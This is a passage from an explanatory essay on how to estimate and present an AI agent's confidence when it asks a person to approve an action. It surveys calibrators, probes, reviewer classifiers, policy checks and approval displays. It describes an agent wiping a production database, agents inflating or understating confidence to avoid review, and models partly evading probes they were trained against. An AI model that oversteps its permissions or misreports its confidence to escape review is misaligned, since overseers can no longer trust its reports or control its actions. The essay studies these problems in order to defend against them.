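A developer can show the approver an estimate from another source, beside the agent's self-report or in place of it. How much this adds depends on how independent the source is. A source is independent of the agent's incentives if it gains nothing from approval, and of the agent's errors if it can be right where the agent is wrong. It is independent of the agent's account if it doesn't rely on the agent's description of events. A source can have one kind of independence without the others. In the database example, a reviewing model with no stake in approval would still go wrong if it read only the agent's explanation, which wrongly describes the production database as disposable.

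| Source | Independent of incentives? | Independent of errors? | Independent of the agent's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success record | Yes | Yes | If someone else records the outcomes |
| Agreement between repeated samples | Mostly | Only of random errors | If it compares actions |
| Calibrator or probe | Until training rewards its score | Partly | Mostly |
| Separate predictor or reviewer | If its training rewards only accuracy | Partly | If it doesn't see the agent's explanation |
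| Test or policy check | Yes | Yes | If the agent didn't write it |

### The success record

The simplest estimate is how often similar actions have succeeded. A program picks out the past actions that resemble the proposed one and divides the number of successes by the total. If 47 of 50 earlier comparisons between a database and its migration files succeeded, the estimate is 94%. Keeping a log of past actions takes little work, and nothing the agent writes in its request changes the estimate.

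Fifty outcomes can be too few to show whether an action meets a high threshold. A 95% interval for 47 successes out of 50 runs from about 84% to 98%, so the true success rate could be above or below the break-even probability of 90%. If an action needs a 99% chance of success, the approver would want to see about 300 successes in a row. The estimated rate also depends on which actions count as similar. The log of migration comparisons might look excellent because nearly all of them used a disposable database. The relevant comparisons would be those that emptied the production database, and there may never have been one.

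A task's difficulty can predict failure very well. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied 3,492 attempts by seven models at the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. Among attempts still running after 20 steps, this score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the record of the attempt itself reached only about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable to predictions that already used the problem's difficulty and which model was working on it.

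An approver couldn't expect 0.92 in practice, because nobody has 16 other models' results for a new request. The score also gives every attempt at the same problem the same number, so it can't separate a good attempt from a bad one. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an imaginary set of problems, half easy and half hard, where a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A score based only on which problems are hard has an AUROC of 0.90 across the whole set, but 0.50 when comparing two attempts at one problem.

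That blind spot is large. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs by the same model on the same problem accounted for 42%. Some evidence about the individual run must exist, and a stronger predictor might find more of it, because the ones in this study were simple. Most weighed word frequencies, and the largest was a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

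### Agreement between repeated samples

Another approach is to run the agent several times and see whether it does the same thing. With the samples grouped by meaning, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. Suppose the agent proposes the database comparison ten times. Seven commands use a scratch copy as the shadow database, two use the production database and one uses no shadow database at all. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten commands had the same effect and 2.30 if all ten differed.

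The share of samples that match the proposed command is more useful to an approver than the entropy. The entropy is 0.80 whether the proposed command is one of the seven that use the scratch copy or one of the two that use production, while the share is 70% in the first case and 20% in the second. Both measures fail when the agent is consistently wrong. If a misleading configuration file has led the agent to treat the production database as disposable, all ten commands may name that database, giving an entropy of 0 and 100% agreement.

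*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* compares self-assessment with agreement between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Five models each attempted 478 tasks that involved calling tools over several turns, most of them in customer service. For the agreement measures, each model attempted every task three more times. For the self-assessments, each model was asked after its last action whether it had succeeded.

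| Estimate | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs take similar actions | 3 | 0.705 |
| The model assesses its own run | 0 | 0.691 |
| Another model judges that repeated runs reach the same outcome | 3 | 0.686 |
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0.628 |
| Repeated runs end with consistent messages | 3 | 0.603 |

Self-assessment did about as well as the best agreement measures with far less computation. The averages use each method's best version for each combination of model and task set, which slightly favors methods with many versions. There were four versions of comparing actions and two of self-assessment.

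Results also varied widely around these averages. On airline tasks, the outcome comparison had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose stated confidence scored 0.43. On telecom tasks, the same comparison scored 0.34 for GPT-4o mini, while that model's self-assessment scored 0.85. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so agreement usually meant that two runs had failed in the same way. Both samples were small, with 13 failures on the airline tasks and 12 successes on the telecom tasks.

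Developers can rarely repeat whole runs at the moment of approval, because each run carries out its actions unless it uses a test copy of the system. They can safely resample just the next action, but when the researchers tried this with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59.

### Calibrators that read the agent's steps

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimates success from the token probabilities of a whole run. A program summarizes them in 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, and others how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the first and last steps, or how long the run is. The calibrator multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total z into a probability:

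confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a calibrator used only one feature, the fall in average token confidence between the first step and the last, with a weight of −3 and a constant of 2. A fall of 0.2 would give z = 1.4 and a confidence of 80%. A fall of 0.6 would give z = 0.2 and 55%.

Fitting the weights takes less than a second, and scoring a run takes under a millisecond. Collecting runs with known outcomes takes more work, and these experiments used up to 500 for each set of tasks. The developer also needs access to the token probabilities.

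The researchers compared HTC with the agents' stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a very hard test across many disciplines (Humanity's Last Exam). The agents could use tools. The middle rows show the average token probability at the last step, after a simple recalibration.

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
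| ECE: last step, recalibrated | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ECE: HTC | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| AUROC: stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| AUROC: last step, recalibrated | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| AUROC: HTC | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

AUROC is a fairer test of self-report than the large differences in calibration error, because HTC learned from past outcomes and nobody recalibrated the stated confidence. HTC's AUROC is about 0.10 higher than self-report's on the first two sets and only 0.03 higher on the last, where almost all of HTC's advantage comes from having learned how often the agent fails.

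HTC can lose its calibration on a new kind of task. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA was well calibrated on another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.07, but its ECE on GPQA was at least 0.30. Another calibrator, trained on a multiple-choice exam, had an ECE of about 0.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, yet its AUROC there matched that of a calibrator trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself. Its ranking was therefore still sound, and a modest number of new outcomes could correct the scale of its estimates.

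A general version of the calibrator, trained on seven sets of tasks, had an expected calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks not in its training data. This was better than the 0.14 of a calibrator trained on GAIA directly. But the general calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every task.

HTC also scores finished runs. On GPQA, its most important features came from the first and last steps, but an approver reviewing an action mid-task doesn't yet have those from the last step. Zhang, Xiong and Wu suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs.

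### Probes of the model's internal states

A probe estimates confidence from the model's activations instead of its output. The developer records the activations for many past runs, labels each run as a success or failure, and fits a small classifier that predicts the probability of success. Running the probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested probes on three small coding models that worked in a command shell, a database and a Python interpreter. Their main probe takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a formula like HTC's. It had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and its average lead over all nine was 0.06. On the database tasks, its AUROC was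 between 0.79 and 0.84. The instructions for those tasks forbade any statement that changed data, so they are less like the approval example than they sound. The main results include no comparison with self-report.

Other studies do make that comparison, on questions instead of agent tasks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and stated confidence ranked a model's forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04 against 0.09. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Recalibrating the stated figures on the outcomes used to train the probe might have closed most of the calibration gap. But on questions from one new source, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.59, which recalibration can't fix.

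Probes can also predict success before a model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read a model's activations just after it had processed a question. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether the models would answer other sets of knowledge questions correctly, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions. This timing suits approval decisions, which are also made before the outcome is known.

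It is less clear how much a probe adds to what a careful reader could learn from the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a predictor that used only the text. Both may largely be detecting how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already took difficulty into account. Activations could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which a success record can't do.

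In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it didn't detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. On competition math, the probe was still useful for ranking answers, but its probabilities no longer matched the success rate. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected almost perfectly when a model's context had been corrupted, but neither the probe nor the model's stated confidence predicted whether the final answer would be wrong.

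### Separate predictors and reviewers

A developer can also train one model to predict whether other models' answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models to a broad academic exam, each marked right or wrong. The predictor reads the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it, then gives the probability that the answer is correct. This takes about an eighth of a second per response. The table compares the predictor's estimates with each model's P(True) for its own answers.

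| Model that answered | AUROC: own P(True) | AUROC: predictor | ECE: own P(True) | ECE: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The predictor was not trained on answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, so what it learned carries over to new models, but less well to new questions. On trivia, its ECE rose to 0.11, though recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data brought that down to 0.03. In the last row, the strongest of the three models judged its own answers almost as well as the trained predictor did, which supports self-report.

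These predictors judge answers. To check an agent's work, developers more often use a reviewer, a model that inspects the work or the proposed action. A reviewer can share the agent's blind spots even if they come from different companies, as the agreement among optimistic models on coding tasks suggested. The bug-finding reviewers of Kaddour and colleagues became less confident, but they did not reliably get better at telling good work from bad.

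In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, separate classifier models already decide on real approval requests. They let safe actions go ahead and block risky ones, without giving anyone a probability. Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehavior includes attempts to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team users would get the mode by default.

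BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that the classifier receives the user's message and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, but the classifier also lacks information the agent has. If only a configuration file that the agent has read shows that an address belongs to the production database, the classifier can't take that into account.

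BestHub reports that the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the classifier would pass 17 harmful ones and about 9,860 harmless ones, so the chance that a passed request is harmful would be about 0.2%, down from 1%. An approver could use that figure much like a confidence estimate.

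The estimate would be wrong, however, if the requests were harder than those in the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous requests that found a miss rate of 81%. With that rate and the same share of false alarms, a pass would lower the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.8%. Human approvers may not do better. The website Hyrax reports an Anthropic test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

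### Tests and policy checks

Some checks give a yes-or-no result on a narrower question instead of a probability. A software test shows whether the changed code behaves as specified in certain cases. A policy check compares the proposed action with a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who use the classifier but also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

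These checks take effort to write but almost none to run. They don't need data on past outcomes, so they work the first time an agent attempts something, as long as a rule covers the case. In the database example, a rule that compares the production and shadow addresses would cover it.

Rules and tests can miss problems they weren't written to check for. A rule against one deletion command doesn't stop a script that deletes the same files in another way, and a maintainer might still reject code that passes every test. A test also isn't independent if the agent wrote it, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the test.

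An approver should therefore treat a pass as the result of one specific check and not turn it into a general percentage. Sometimes the developer can remove a risk entirely by limiting the agent's permissions. If the agent's account on the production database can read data but not delete it, the approver doesn't need to estimate the chance that a command will wipe the tables.

### Training against an estimate

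An outside estimate can lose its independence if developers use it as a reward. A model trained to raise a probe's score might produce better work, or it might learn activations that raise the score without improving the work. The few direct tests suggest that the training method matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probes while training models to write less toxic text. Toxicity remained detectable when the model was trained to prefer one response over another, but the model partly evaded the probe when it was trained to imitate examples. Toxic text is easy to recognize without a probe, so the result may not hold for overconfidence.

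*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to correct its own factual errors, using rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the new model's text. This prevented the new model from raising its reward by rearranging its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that misled the frozen copy. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The rest came from using probes to flag doubtful claims and then correcting them.

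A source can also degrade when nobody trains against it, as token entropy did in Hathidara's experiments. HTC may have the same problem because it relies on token probabilities. Success records and tests are less prone to this because they depend on what happened, but an agent rewarded for a good record could still improve its record by proposing many trivial actions. The safest arrangement is to have at least one source that is not used to train the agent or to choose between versions of it.

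### What only the agent might know

The best argument for self-report is that the agent may have information no outside estimator has. Part of this argument is that a model can use introspection to judge whether its own answer is right in a way other models can't. Researchers have tested this claim by having models predict each other's success.

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions Llama would answer correctly, without showing them Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weak evidence against introspection, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done equally well. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct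 answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a more sensitive test. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, about 80% of the time for factual ones, so another model's activations can substitute for its own. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On this subset, a model's own activations did better for factual questions, raising the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 for the three main models, but gave no advantage for math.

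A model's internal states thus seem to contain a little information about what it can recall that isn't available from outside the model. No one has found similar information about whether its reasoning will work. Researchers used a probe to find the information about recall, and the model's stated confidence may not reflect it. Neither study tested an agent in the middle of a task.

The stronger part of the argument is that the agent has ordinary information about the task. By the time it asks for approval, it has read files, seen error messages and abandoned some approaches. A success record contains none of this, and Claude Code's classifier is designed to ignore most of it. A reviewer could read the full log, but that takes time and money, and the log may not include the agent's reasoning. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, self-assessment matched three repeated runs with only one extra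 question, which suggests that models can use some of this information. But the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues followed four models over as many as 50 steps and found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a prediction based on the step number alone.

A percentage is also a poor way to pass on such information. If the agent in the example had written that it was treating the database at a certain address as disposable, the approver could have looked up the address.

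## Ways to use confidence in an approval request

Suppose the database agent again reports 90% confidence, but only 75% of its past actions at that confidence level succeeded. The command's break-even probability, above which approving is better than refusing, is 90%. A developer could use the agent's reported confidence in at least seven ways.

| Design | What the approver would see |
|---|---|
| The agent's number | "Confidence: 90%" |
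| A recalibrated number | "Estimated chance of success: 75%" |
| A coarse label | "Below the threshold for this action" |
| Reasons for doubt | "I assume the database at this address is disposable. I haven't checked what it contains." |
| A delayed estimate | The command alone, then "75%" after the approver records a first judgment |
| Routing only | No figure, because software has already used it to decide whether to ask a person |
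| No figure | The command and facts about it |

### Numbers and labels

The agent's stated confidence helps only if it is accurate near the break-even probability and tends to be higher for actions that succeed. This agent's stated confidence isn't accurate, so an approver who trusted it would expect to break even but would lose 1.5 points on average by approving.

Recalibration corrects the figure to 75% if the developer has enough outcomes from similar actions by the same version of the model. It helps little if the agent reports nearly the same confidence for good and bad actions, as Kaddour and colleagues found with GPT-5.2-Codex's patches.

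Two experiments compared a calibrated number with a coarser signal. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 loan specialists approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. An AI model trained on past loans estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Every specialist decided ten applications without the AI, ten with its estimate as a number, and thirty knowing only whether the estimate was above a threshold, with ten each at 30%, 50% and 70%. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

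In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 2,000 people, who could search the web, judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. To produce the AI's estimate, the researchers took the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the words "true" and "false" and recalibrated them against the known answers. In the coarse version, participants saw one of only three figures: 24%, 57% or 81%.

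| | Loan decisions correct | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68% | 68.9% |
| People with the estimate as a number | 70% | 72.3% |
| People with a coarse estimate | 74% (above or below 50%) | 72.5% (three levels) |
| The AI alone | 82% | 73.3% |

The coarse signal beat the number by 4 points in the loan experiment, or 3 after the researchers accounted for differences between applications. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, but they gave their own judgment too much weight. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the specialist gives 60% of the weight to their own estimate and 40% to the AI's. The result is 45%, so the specialist denies the loan. If the specialist learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and assumes it is 80% because such estimates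 average 80%, the result is 53% and the specialist approves the loan. The coarse signal offsets the bias by making a borderline recommendation look as strong as an average one.

The cutoff has to be right, because messages based on 30% or 70% did no better than having no AI. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, the best cutoff is approximately the break-even probability for someone who knows only the AI's estimate. That is 50% for these loans, because both kinds of mistake were equally bad, and 90% for the database command. A developer who uses a label must therefore know the payoffs of each action. If the approver knows that the site is down, the threshold is lower, but a label based on 90% hides the estimate they need to compare with it.

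Coarsening made no significant difference in the fact-checking experiment, where people could find information the AI didn't have. An approver who knows whether anyone has tested the backup is in a similar position, so a label would probably help less than it did with loans. If the agent gains from approval, a label with a sharp cutoff also gives it an exact figure to aim for. It is safer to base the label on an estimate the agent can't influence.

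### Doubts in words and delayed estimates

A written reason for doubt helps if it is specific enough to check. An approver who reads "I haven't checked what this database contains" knows what to do next, while one who reads "75%" does not. But an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake, like the one that wiped a production database, has no doubts to report. Asking that agent to list its assumptions could still have exposed the error.

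The approver also has to read the text. In a survey of 115 software practitioners (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*), 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Approvers are more likely to read a short list of assumptions, and software can check some of them. But an agent that gains from approval still has a reason to leave out an assumption that might count against it, and no scoring rule rewards an honest list the way the Brier score rewards an honest probability.

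A developer can try to reduce anchoring by showing an estimate only after the approver has made a first judgment. In their loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong showed the AI's signal before the application in about one case in ten, and sometimes asked for the specialist's own estimate before revealing the second source. Neither change systematically affected decisions.

Delaying the estimate can help only if the approver first forms an independent opinion for it to correct, and someone who clicks through the first screen hasn't formed one. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The extra step may be worth the time for a rare, irreversible command, but on dozens of routine requests it would mostly add clicks.

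### Letting confident cases skip review

People put less effort into checking when the AI is confident. In the first stage of their study, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Whenever the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

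The best policy therefore let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's estimates for the remaining cases and 74.7% when they didn't, so showing the estimates for those cases added almost nothing. Lower effort reduced accuracy only modestly. The main problem was that participants trusted their own information too much, and the researchers estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

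Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the policy would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, using its stated probabilities after recalibration. With web access, Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimate and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would reach 86.7% and leave 14% of the statements to people. This is a serious argument for letting stated confidence replace some human review, but it depends on the model. GPT-4o's stated probabilities gave an accuracy of 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true.

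Skipping human review when confidence is high is much more dangerous when an agent rates its own actions than in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI was not rewarded for avoiding review. An agent trained with rewards for completing tasks would benefit from reporting enough confidence to skip approval, and the people who might notice the exaggeration would no longer see the requests. Honest mistakes would also get through, because an agent that confuses two databases can be very sure of its command.

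The cutoffs don't carry over either. Approving every database command with a 69% chance of success would lose 2.1 points per command on average. A stricter cutoff fails if the confidence figures are wrong. For example, only about a fifth of the patches that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly certain about worked. If a developer wants some actions to run without approval, fixed rules about what those actions can affect are a safer basis than the agent's confidence.

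### The one-way rule

Under a one-way rule, low confidence can trigger extra review, but high confidence can never reduce it. For example, a fixed rule could send every command that touches a production database to a person. If the agent reports less than 60% confidence, the software also requires a dry run or a second reviewer. If it reports 99%, the person still reviews the command and all other usual checks still apply.

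The argument for the rule is that an agent seeking approval gains nothing by understating its confidence. A low figure is therefore believable, like a seller's admission of a fault, but a high figure could be inflated to win approval.

The main objection is that training may teach the agent to stop voicing doubt. Extra review can delay a task or end in refusal, so an agent rewarded for completing tasks has an incentive to report confidence just above the level that triggers review. In the incentive model described earlier, suppose avoiding the extra check is worth 0.0064 and accuracy has a weight of 1. The agent then does better by reporting 60% for every action whose true chance is between 52% and 60%. With a larger reward for avoiding review, the agent could stop reporting low confidence altogether.

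If training suppressed the agent's reports of low confidence, the approver would lose those warnings but keep the ordinary review. That is no worse than having no confidence figure, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as reassurance and the ordinary level of review doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If software runs every action automatically unless the agent reports doubt, a high figure does reduce review. A developer can also check for suppression by comparing versions of a model. If reports of low confidence become rarer while failures don't, training has probably suppressed those reports.

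*The Confidence Game* (2026) argues that an agent can gain by understating its confidence. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between delegating a task to an agent and doing it herself, and she learns about the agent's ability only when she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that the user does the task herself and never sees it fail. An agent whose approval requests display its success record would have a similar motive. This understatement wastes reviewers' time and makes the record look better than it should, but it doesn't let a dangerous action skip review. When the researchers tested a language-model agent, it severely overstated its confidence in nearly every state of the game, so overstatement looks like the larger problem.

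A one-way rule also catches only the failures that come with low confidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a classifier that labels an agent's tools by what they can do, such as deleting files or spending money. When a rule banned a kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered. Sending low-confidence labels to the user cut this to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so most of the classifier's mistakes came with high confidence.

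Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence fell about as much during successful coding attempts as during failed ones, so a trigger based on that drop would flag both. *Last Step Matters* reports that early uncertainty can't predict failure on long tasks. The pattern was the same whether the agent gave its confidence inside a tool call, just before it or in a separate reply. A one-way rule therefore works best with a quick extra check, such as a dry run, and shouldn't be the only way for a risky action to reach a person.

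### What people look at before approving

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners mostly judged a request by what the action could affect. The table shows some of the responses from the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82% |
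| More likely to allow access with a clearly limited scope | 81% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Less likely to allow file deletion | 69% |
| Less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| More likely to allow an action if they trust the tool or its vendor | 57% |

These factors do not include the agent's confidence in the particular action, perhaps because people rarely see a confidence figure when they decide. Some of the 18 practitioners interviewed also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes.

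People don't always check what they know matters. About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). Those who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to databases or production settings without close review. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

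Many approval requests give the approver little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Approval prompts showed commands instead of their effects on files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

Yan compared three ways of controlling an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

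| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so the rules left most decisions for later. People then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Participants weren't assigned to groups entirely at random, because Yan later added extra participants only to the group with standing rules. Some unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

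The automated reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. So even a confidence signal that always picked the right requests for review would leave a large problem, because the person also has to recognize why the action is wrong.

### Consequences or a probability

Hossain and colleagues addressed that problem with the display that states an action's overall effect. This display led to the fewest unsafe approvals in their experiment. It quotes the user's original restriction, identifies the exact file and recipient, explains how earlier steps led to the request, and links each claim to a record of events. The record comes from a separate monitor, so the agent can't influence it by describing its actions favorably.

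People took longer to decide when they had more information. The median decision took 16 seconds with only a short description of the action, 33 with the statement of consequences and 39 with a full log. The statement was less effective when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the statement or the log.

The monitor can be wrong too. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six because its evidence was incomplete. An approver can respond to "unknown" by looking for the missing evidence. A summary that confidently describes the wrong consequences could mislead people as easily as an inflated percentage.

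For a risky action, facts about scope, reversibility and consequences usually help the approver more than a probability does. They determine how much a failure would destroy, and so how high the chance of success needs to be. For the database command, a complete backup can lower the break-even probability from 90% to 50%, but an approver given only a confidence figure would have to find out about the backup separately. The approver or a program can also check these facts before the action runs, while checking whether "90%" was accurate requires many outcomes. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan compared such facts with a confidence figure, so this conclusion rests on the logic of the decision and on indirect evidence.

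Withholding the confidence figure makes sense when the developer hasn't tested it on similar actions or when tests show that it barely separates good actions from bad ones. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives an example from data analysis. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat of an analysis, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Its estimates were least informative when the data contained no real effect, which is when a warning mattered most. In those cases, they had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results and clustered between 30 and 70 out of 100. A developer can still record such figures for testing without showing them to anyone. The request should also leave out phrases like "this is completely safe", since people infer confidence from wording.

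A tested probability is most useful once the approver knows what is at stake. The line "This will empty all 22 tables in the production database" would have been enough reason to refuse the original database command, however confident the agent was. Suppose instead that the user wants a migration, a tested backup exists, and the remaining question is whether the migration will finish before customers return in the morning. A recalibrated estimate of 75% would then give the approver a good reason to try the migration on a copy first or choose a longer maintenance window.
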